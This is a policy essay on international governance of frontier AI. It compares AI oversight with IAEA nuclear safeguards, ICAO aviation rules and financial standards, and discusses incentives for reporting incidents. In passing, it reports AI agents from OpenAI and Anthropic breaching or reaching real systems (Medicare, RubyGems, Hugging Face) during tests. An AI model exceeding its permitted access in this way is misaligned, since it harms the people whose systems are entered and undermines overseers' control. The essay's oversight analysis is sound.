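A company that never searches its records has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through billions of runs, and then faced a public rebuke from a prime minister and calls for its prosecution. A competitor that ran similar tests but never checked its records would have avoided that criticism in September. Deadlines that run from discovery strengthen the incentive not to search, because they start only for companies that do.

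Suppose, for illustration, that reporting a breach costs a company $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that outsiders discover one unreported breach in ten. If discovery brings the same $5 million loss plus a fine, hiding the breach is cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $45 million. New York's maximum fine is $3 million. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $1 million and the loss from discovery stayed at $5 million, a fine of just over $5 million would make reporting cheaper.

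Aviation has tried protecting people who report safety problems. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots would not trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but these protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

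In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported, except in cases such as gross negligence. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. They had evidently known about hundreds of problems that they weren't reporting, though the increase doesn't prove that flying became safer.

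AI companies could benefit from the same kind of exchange. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, writes that OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a service for distributing software, two months before the one at Hugging Face, and that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached real systems during similar tests. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that reporting also makes it normal to notice and admit mistakes.

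Confidential reporting suits AI companies less well than pilots. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides them among thousands of others, but if only a handful of companies could have built the agent, anyone in the industry could guess which one did. A company may also profit from the haste that caused its mistake, whereas pilots risk dying from theirs. And the company's name can't be kept from the victims of a break-in, because they need to know who broke in.

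Australia is considering both protections and penalties for AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to explore protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on Australian rules that limit how agencies may use information about cyberattacks. Another recommendation is to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The two measures can work together if prosecutors have to build their case without the company's own report. Lawmakers would also need to require monitoring, as Lehane suggests, and set the reporting deadline from when a competent developer should have noticed the incident, so that companies cannot gain time by failing to look for incidents.

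## What the International Atomic Energy Agency does and how well it has worked

Reporting rules depend heavily on what companies know and choose to disclose. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly to check one another's claims about nuclear material independently. Its inspectors have worked for more than sixty years, long enough to judge fairly how well these checks work. But the agency has three different roles, and people who call for "an IAEA for AI" rarely specify which one they mean.

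### Three roles under one roof

The agency promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology. It trains radiotherapists and advises countries that want nuclear power. In the 1990s it helped rid Zanzibar's main island of the tsetse fly by releasing males sterilized with radiation. An AI agency with this role would give poorer countries computing power, models and trained staff, and would not need to inspect anyone.

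The agency also publishes safety standards, on everything from reactor design to the transport of waste. These bind its own operations and the projects it assists, but are otherwise advisory. Each country decides whether to put them into law, and national regulators license the plants. A separate safety convention obliges its members to report to one another on how they keep their reactors safe, but it carries no penalties. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to impose stricter design requirements, but in February 2015 a conference of its members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. OpenAI's standards paper of September 2026 describes something close to the agency's advisory standards, with common specifications that each government may adopt or ignore.

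The agency's third role, and the one most people have in mind, is nuclear safeguards, which are checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States accept these checks through binding agreements that give inspectors a legal right of access. The inspectors verify only where the uranium is, and others are responsible for reactor safety.

The agency cannot shut down a plant under any of its three roles. In 2023, Altman and his colleagues asked for an authority that could restrict a model's deployment, which is more power than the IAEA has over any reactor. In its 2026 standards paper, OpenAI asks for much less than nuclear safeguards and leaves inspection to national governments.

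The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices its use, and these roles can conflict. The United States broke up its own Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because critics thought a body that promoted nuclear power could not regulate it strictly. The IAEA has kept both roles for a political reason, since many of its members joined to get help with nuclear technology.

### Access in return for inspection

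President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union's first test of a thermonuclear device. He wanted the nuclear powers to hand over some of their uranium to an international body, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Countries approved the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* in 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. Under the Statute, the agency must "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose.

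The two aims belong together because civilian programmes can produce the ingredients of a bomb. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the agency's 1965 rules, which describe the peaceful technology as "closely coupled" with the production of material for weapons. Sharing that technology would also spread some of the ability to make weapons material, so countries had to accept inspection in return for access.

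Eisenhower's uranium bank was little used, since the superpowers preferred to supply friendly countries directly. For a decade, inspectors could visit only the particular plants and materials that a country had agreed to put under their supervision. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had nuclear weapons undertook to pursue disarmament.

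Access to civilian nuclear technology could also help a country develop nuclear weapons. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The bargain is also unequal. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States do not have to accept the full inspections required of other treaty members. They offer the agency a list of facilities, and it inspects some of them. India, Israel and Pakistan, which remain outside the treaty, accept inspection only of particular items, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of models for AI governance, calls the result "structural domination" because the countries that accept full inspection have little control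 over how the system enforces its rules.

Several writers have looked for an AI version of the bargain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses earlier work by Klein and Patrick, who examined the NPT's conditional access as a model. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the most detailed version, in which countries could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. That would give governments a much more tangible reason to join than the comparable test results OpenAI has offered. But a country that accepted inspection in 1970 hoped to gain a reactor it could not build. Under Belfield's proposal, many countries would have to accept inspections just to keep buying chips they can already buy, so they might fairly see it as a threat rather than a bargain.

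### From declaration to the Security Council

A country with a full nuclear safeguards agreement goes through the following steps. Most of the rules come from INFCIRC/153, a model text that the agency published in 1972.

1. **Declaration.** The government lists its nuclear material and describes every plant that handles it. Originally it had to describe a new plant about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the current rule it must do so as soon as it decides to build.
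2. **Material accounting.** Operators measure what enters and leaves each part of a plant and regularly take stock of what is there. Inspectors then calculate the material unaccounted for: opening stock, plus additions, minus removals, minus closing stock. In a perfectly measured plant with no theft, the answer would be zero.
3. **Seals and cameras.** These watch over material between visits, so that inspectors need not measure everything again. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, but it means somebody has to recount.
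4. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the books with the plant. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary lists the tricks they look for, which include dummy fuel rods and material borrowed from another plant for the length of the visit.
5. **Report to the Board.** The agency's staff draw a conclusion about each country every year. If inspectors find a breach, the director general takes it to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 countries, which decides whether the country is in "non-compliance".
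6. **Referral.** The Board must report non-compliance to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency can withdraw its own help and suspend a country's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Technical staff do most of the work in the first four steps, but governments vote in the last two, and they consider much more than the evidence.

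### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The agency uses a "significant quantity" as its threshold for how much missing nuclear material matters. This is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon, and uses these conversion times to plan how often to inspect.

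| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
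| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The detection deadlines are already long for the most dangerous materials. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a critique of the system, quotes the agency's principle that the time allowed to detect a diversion should roughly match the time needed to convert the material into weapon parts. A country that had secretly prepared everything else could start converting plutonium metal right after one monthly inspection and finish in ten days, about three weeks before the next.

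Measurement error is a harder limit to overcome. Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel, about what Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle, and measures it with an error of 1%. Its yearly accounts are then uncertain by 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Inspectors who find 50 kg unaccounted for can't tell whether someone stole enough for six bombs or the instruments were slightly off.

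If the 80 kg is the standard deviation of a normally distributed error, and inspectors set an alarm to go off by mistake in one year out of twenty, a theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take roughly 260 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs, before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing from the accounts. Closing the accounts every month helps against a sudden theft, but much less against someone who takes a little at a time, especially if the instruments are always wrong in the same direction.

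In 2003 Japan acknowledged a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium over 25 years at an older plant in Tokai, then revised the figure to 59 kg after correcting its calculations. Apparently none was stolen. Because accounting alone cannot settle such cases, the IAEA also relies on cameras, seals and frequent inspection at large plants. An AI agency would also need to combine weak checks, and it would probably start with much worse measurement tools.

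### Iraq, North Korea and the search for undeclared plants

Even accurate accounts of nuclear material cover only what inspectors know about. Iraq joined the NPT and accepted regular inspections, and the inspectors found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, teams with much wider powers uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme. Annual inspections of declared facilities had left it "virtually undetected", according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Some of the work had taken place in other buildings at the research centre inspectors were visiting. Iraq had also begun preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, hoping to finish before the inspectors returned.

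Iraq's legal duty had covered all its nuclear material, but inspectors had concentrated on whether its declaration was correct and had few means of finding out whether it was complete. The agency responded with reforms called Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA, existing agreements allowed some improvements, such as the use of satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the cloths for tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. Other improvements required new legal authority, which countries grant by signing an Additional Protocol, based on a model that the Board approved in 1997 (INFCIRC/540).

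A country with an additional protocol must provide information on its whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and on related work such as making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use only if the country has a protocol. Signing is voluntary, and 148 countries had signed by October 2017.

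In North Korea the agency's new methods quickly produced evidence of undeclared nuclear activity, but diplomacy failed to stop the country from building a bomb. In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported about 90 grams of plutonium from a single batch of fuel. Samples from the plant suggested there had been several batches, and American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste sites. In February 1993, nine months after the first inspection, the agency demanded access to both. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council, which urged the country to comply but imposed no penalty. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and inspectors monitored the freeze until they were expelled in 2002. North Korea left the treaty a month later and tested a bomb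 in 2006.

Inspectors can help a cooperative government prove that it has disarmed, as they did in South Africa. The country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The agency's inspectors then went through years of production records and concluded that they had accounted for the nuclear material. AI developers that want to prove they have kept to a limit would be in a similar position, though few will be as willing to share their records.

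No country is known to have built a bomb with material that was under nuclear safeguards at the time. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 could have them in the 1970s. American alliances and pressure probably deserve at least as much credit for limiting the spread as inspections do. Still, inspections have made it slow and risky to build a bomb using a declared civilian plant, which would otherwise be the easiest route, so Iraq, North Korea and others tried to hide their work elsewhere.

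### Iran

Iran is the hardest test of the safeguards system, and at the end of 2026 the system is failing that test. The Board first found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, after the discovery of nuclear work that Iran had concealed for years. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and in a 2015 deal Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear program and wider inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021.

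On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks at 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and was a short technical step from the 90% enrichment that weapons designers prefer. After the attacks, the agency could not establish the stock's size, composition or location. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant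 at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started.

This kind of knowledge quickly becomes outdated. Inspectors should normally verify such uranium every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story in Newsday. They had visited only the power station at Bushehr, although many of Iran's other plants had survived the 2025 attacks undamaged.

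The Board was slow to use its powers. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States point out that reporting non-compliance is mandatory and that the Board put it off at meeting after meeting. The Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after finding it non-compliant. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can each veto Security Council action, voted against.

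The delay had a reasonable motive, since the Board hoped that Iran would change course. It is also unclear whether acting faster would have helped. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in September 2025, as Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports, and Iran responded by suspending an arrangement for renewed inspections that it had signed less than three weeks earlier. At the Security Council in October 2026, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 19 November the four Western powers were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

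Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to bomb it again. It also worries that others will misuse what inspectors learn, and it has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. Iran is still legally obliged to admit inspectors, and its own concealment began the dispute, but any inspected party might share its worry. A list of what a country has and where it keeps it is useful to an attacker, and governments can see that North Korea expelled its inspectors, built bombs and has not suffered such an attack. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, describes how Iran responded by criticising the agency and challenging Grossi's impartiality. An AI inspectorate would face the same suspicion if a member thought its findings could lead to sabotage of a data centre or help a competitor.

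### Can an AI inspector count anything?

Researchers have argued over the comparison for years. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress how different the two technologies are. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that people can learn from a nuclear policy that would not work for AI, and that the ambition of early nuclear plans makes bold ideas easier to discuss today. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that anyone should copy the agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and ranks the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Whether that is right depends on several features of nuclear technology that AI may not share.

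Nuclear material is scarce, hard to make and can be in only one place at a time, so a stocktaking would show the loss if a thief took 8 kg of plutonium. It would not show the theft of an AI model's parameters, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes the related objection that AI capabilities have no equivalent of a countable material, so an agency that does not solve this problem would copy the IAEA's form "without [its] epistemic foundation".

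Belfield proposes counting what goes into a model. Training at the frontier takes huge, costly data centres full of advanced chips, which he treats as the counterpart of nuclear material. Many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods he looked at. He concedes that his scheme would lose much of its appeal if better training methods reduced the need for computing power. That has partly happened, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10²⁶ operations that he took as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. His argument still holds for the largest training runs, but smaller ones now matter too.

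Inspectors also need to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. That distinction has always been blurred for nuclear technology, because a country that can enrich uranium for power stations can keep going until it has enough for a bomb. But inspectors can at least check the enrichment level. Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, and no power station needs 90%. There is no such number for an AI model that finds flaws in software, because a hospital's defenders and its attackers would use the same ability, and the difference lies in who is using it and why.

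A deeper difference is that nuclear safeguards exist to detect material being diverted from peaceful to military use, while the loss of control that worries Altman could begin in a civilian laboratory doing what it said it would do. Preventing that is closer to preventing a reactor accident, which is the job of national regulators, supported by IAEA standards that are mostly advisory. People who want binding inspections to keep AI under control are therefore asking for a kind of legal force that the IAEA has for safeguards but has never had for preventing accidents.

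The visibility of large training runs is a better argument for the comparison. By Belfield's estimate, a training run in 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide that from a satellite, whereas Iraq and Iran both hid enrichment work. Satellite images would not show what the computers were doing, though. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, as they did in Iran, but a computer that has finished training a model can switch immediately to harmless work and leave no comparable trace.

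### Rivals and time

The first attempt at the nuclear cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union that Altman cites failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to Hatz, researchers who have studied the plan conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they warn against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. OpenAI's combination of American leadership and tighter chip export controls seems open to the same objection from China.

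The United States and the Soviet Union did cooperate on the NPT in the 1960s. By then each could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from third countries. The Soviets worried most about West Germany. Inspections under the treaty have never limited either power's own arsenal, and the world's stock of warheads went on growing until 1986. The two powers limited their own weapons through separate treaties and checked compliance themselves, at first with satellites and later by inspecting each other's bases. A rule that slowed the leading AI developers would therefore resemble those treaties more than the IAEA. But the United States and China could follow the IAEA's example fairly closely if they only wanted to keep dangerous models away from everyone else.

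Governments would also have to agree that the danger is real. After Hiroshima, no government doubted what a nuclear weapon could do. Many of the researchers in Hatz's review point out that AI has had no comparable event and that experts still disagree about the risks.

Nuclear inspection took decades to develop. The agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima, adopted its first inspection rules in 1961 and carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway. The model agreement covering all of a country's nuclear material came a decade later, and the Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors find undeclared activities, followed in 1997. If AI inspection took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the first inspection would take place in 2039 and a protocol for finding undeclared projects would follow in 2074. The starting date is arbitrary, but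 moving it by a few years would make little difference because developers replace their best models every few months.

Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades, and he recommends starting with small steps, such as shared tests and a stronger network of safety institutes. The nuclear rules also began modestly in 1961, when they covered only small reactors, and countries extended them later. Governments can also move faster after a shock if an organisation is already in place. They adopted the accident notification convention five months after Chernobyl, and it helped that the agency in Vienna already had staff and members and could write the draft.

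## What aviation and financial rules add to the comparison

In Altman's other two models, aviation safety and financial standards, national regulators inspect companies, while international bodies write common rules and check on the regulators. Neither model uses international inspectors who visit plants. Countries with large markets penalize those that fall short. OpenAI's standards paper of September 2026 proposed much the same division of work but did not include penalties.

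### Common rules, national regulators

In late 1944, 52 governments spent about a month negotiating the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The system depends largely on three articles of the treaty, whose text is in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000):

- Article 37 commits members to make their rules as uniform as they practicably can. ICAO's council adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote.
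- Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard, but the state must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO tells the other members.
- Article 33 requires members to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crew, provided that the rules behind a certificate are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

Article 33 is an example of mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates as its own. Article 38 makes it easier for reluctant governments to join, because they can disagree openly with one standard and keep the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore calls the standards "presumptively binding" in its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013).

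Aviation also offers mixed support for Altman's claim that rival powers can govern a dangerous technology together. Rivals eventually followed the same rules, but they joined a system that others had already built. The Soviet Union, America's main rival, didn't join ICAO until 1970, after the system had been growing for a quarter of a century. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that China's aviation law now accepts foreign certificates on the same condition as Article 33.

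### One aircraft, several approvals

The Boeing 737 MAX went through the usual certification steps. Boeing applied to the FAA in 2012, and in March 2017 the FAA certified that the design met American safety rules. Regulators elsewhere then had to decide whether to accept it. The European Union's regulator accepted it the same month, relying mostly on the FAA's work under an agreement between the two. Repeating every test would have taken years.

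When the Indonesian airline Lion Air bought the aircraft, Indonesia accepted the design too, then issued a certificate of airworthiness for each plane on its register. If Lion Air flew one to Singapore, Singapore had to recognise Indonesia's certificate under Article 33. A passenger boarding there relied on Indonesia to check the maintenance, on the FAA to check the design, and on Boeing for much of the evidence.

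OpenAI wants something similar for AI, so that an audit in one jurisdiction can count in another. If CAISI tested a model's cyber abilities by an agreed method, Japan could accept the result and test only what mattered locally, such as how the model behaves in Japanese. That would avoid much duplicated work, but a mistake at CAISI would affect every country that accepted its tests.

### Auditing governments

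A country that recognises another's certificates needs some assurance that the other country's regulator is competent. ICAO provides this by auditing governments. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the audits don't cover airlines or airports. Auditors look for eight things, including an aviation law, qualified staff, a licensing process, continuing surveillance and a way to resolve safety problems inspectors find. By January 2025, the audits had covered 187 member states.

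Auditors work through a standard list of questions, and a state's main score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it is satisfactory. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67% for audits from 2022 to 2024. States did worst at resolving known safety problems (57%) and at surveillance (63%). Governments apparently find it easier to pass an aviation law than to keep checking that airlines obey it, and AI audits would probably show the same pattern.

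ICAO cannot fine a state or close an airport. If its auditors find a serious gap in oversight that creates an immediate risk, ICAO sends the details to all members, which decide for themselves what to do. In early 2015 it found such a gap in Thailand, and Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines.

The United States also runs its own assessments. The FAA sends inspectors to a country's aviation authority and rates the country Category 1 if its oversight meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a Category 2 country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer surveillance, but cannot add or change services. Airlines that don't yet fly to the United States cannot start. Both groups can still offer the barred services by hiring aircraft and crews from a properly supervised airline.

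The FAA gave Costa Rica a Category 2 rating in May 2019, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica’s IASA Rating* (2019). The rating put pressure on the government through the country's airlines, which had done nothing wrong but could no longer open routes to the United States. The European Union has gone further and banned all the airlines of some countries from its airspace.

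Trager and colleagues give this system considerable credit for making flying safer. They note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although airlines carried far more passengers in 2019. Jet engines, radar and better training must account for much of the improvement, but international rules helped to spread them.

### What the 737 MAX showed

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The software acted on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

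The FAA had long let Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf because it lacked the staff to do everything itself. About 1,500 employees had this authority, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Such delegation is normal in aviation and had worked well for decades.

The trouble began during flight testing in 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS, software it had planned to use only at high speed, to low speeds. It also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds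 in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later.

Other regulators then stopped deferring to the FAA. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash and the EU a day later, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis to ground the aircraft. The United States followed the next day. The FAA let the MAX return in November 2020, but the EU waited until January 2021, after its own review and test flights, and China until December 2021. Mutual recognition had helped a dangerous design spread around the world, but regulators could still stop accepting it.

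AI companies know far more about their models than any government does, as Boeing did about its aircraft, so an agency that refused their help would learn less. But the Boeing case suggests two rules for relying on a developer's assessments. A late change that makes a model more capable should reopen the assessment, and the developer should have to hand over its worst test results as well as its final report. Congress passed a version of the second rule for aircraft makers in 2020.

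Governments should also keep enough experts of their own to challenge the lead regulator's assessments. Europe and China could challenge the FAA because they build and certify airliners themselves. Very few countries could evaluate a frontier AI model themselves, so most would have to accept an American assessment on trust or reject it without being able to say why.

### Banks and blacklists

Financial rules have even less legal force. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors formed in 1974, has no power over any bank. More than 100 countries nevertheless followed its 1988 accord and required banks to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, so that owners would absorb the first losses. A bank needed at least $8 million of this capital to lend $100 million to ordinary businesses, but only $4 million to lend the same amount for homes, because home loans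 counted as half as risky.

From the 2000s, the committee let large banks calculate many of these risks with their own models. In 2013 it compared how banks rated the same borrowers and found that differences between their models could move a bank's reported capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. Some differences were honest disagreements, but banks profit from holding less capital, so they had a reason to prefer models that made their loans look safe.

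As a remedy, the committee agreed in 2017 to set a floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk figure cannot fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula requires $8 million, the bank's models cannot reduce that below $5.8 million. AI standards could likewise let developers use their own tests to raise the risk estimate from a common test freely, but to lower it only slightly. Voluntary rules can also be slow to take effect. Both Britain and the EU have postponed parts of the 2017 package.

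The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis, watches for dangers to the financial system. It publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and regulators require those banks to hold extra capital. Its members include the United States and China, and its decisions do not legally bind them. Of the existing bodies, it is probably the closest to the forum Altman described in July, which would also analyse risks and set standards without replacing national regulators.

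The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) applies the most pressure. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has 40 recommendations for national laws and agencies. Countries review one another, and those with serious weaknesses go on a "grey" list, or a "black" one in the worst cases. Banks elsewhere then examine payments to and from a listed country more closely, or stop handling them. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

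According to Trager and colleagues, the share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They caution that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has declined, because criminals hide it. AI rules could have the same weakness, since a country could pass every law on a list and still not know what its companies' models were doing.

The lists also work best against countries without powerful allies. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but repeatedly declined Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

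### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose combining these methods in an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the minimum standards and could enforce them. Each country's own regulator would license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Smaller countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

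Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse to import AI products from those countries, or other goods that depended on those countries' AI, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. To stay certified, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law. Punishment would therefore be automatic unless a government acted to avoid it, whereas most agreements leave each member to decide whether to punish a violator.

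The plan has an advantage over an IAEA for AI. American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials Chinese ones, so neither side would have to let foreigners see its most valuable secrets. But it would be much harder to hide those secrets from the people who write the standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could adopt a standard that a government recommended without fully explaining the technical reasons for it. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to accept such a standard from the other.

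The United States would fail the audit today because it has no federal frontier AI law and no agency that licenses models. An international organization would have no national regulator to check.

The trade penalty would also put the least pressure on the countries where the rules matter most. In aviation, a bad rating hurts Costa Rica because it needs American routes far more than the United States needs Costa Rican flights. In AI, the rules matter most for the United States and China, which have the leading developers and enormous markets of their own. The EU could use its market to put pressure on both, but it would lose access to the best models if they refused to comply. Trager and colleagues concede that the whole agreement could collapse if a few key markets left.

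A ban on goods that embody AI is also hard to enforce. An airport can turn away a plane, but a customs officer can't tell from a car's brakes whether an uncertified model helped to design them. Belfield's later version avoids this problem by making certification a condition for buying advanced chips, which customs officers can count.

Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would start a six-month process to agree on the organization's structure. Governments have held several summits since, but none has created the organization. Debate has moved partly toward industry-led schemes. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, find that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. But regulators could also ground airlines and close nuclear plants, and that threat makes it easier for an industry group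 to persuade a careless member.

### Amodei's regulator and Altman's forum

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes starting with US regulation modelled on the FAA. Models trained with more than a set amount of compute would need third-party testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism.

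OpenAI's June blueprint also asked for mandatory tests, but its testers could not stop a release. Amodei's plan is stronger on this point and closer to aviation, where an uncertified airliner cannot carry passengers. The plan's compute threshold would need regular updates, though, as California's does.

Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private organisations do the testing. The second option resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing, except that the testers would not work for the developer. They could still become too lenient if developers chose and paid them, so the government would need to assign them or check their work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, which gives much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure risk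 or set up the bodies to assess it. Amodei's essay also leaves much of this unspecified.

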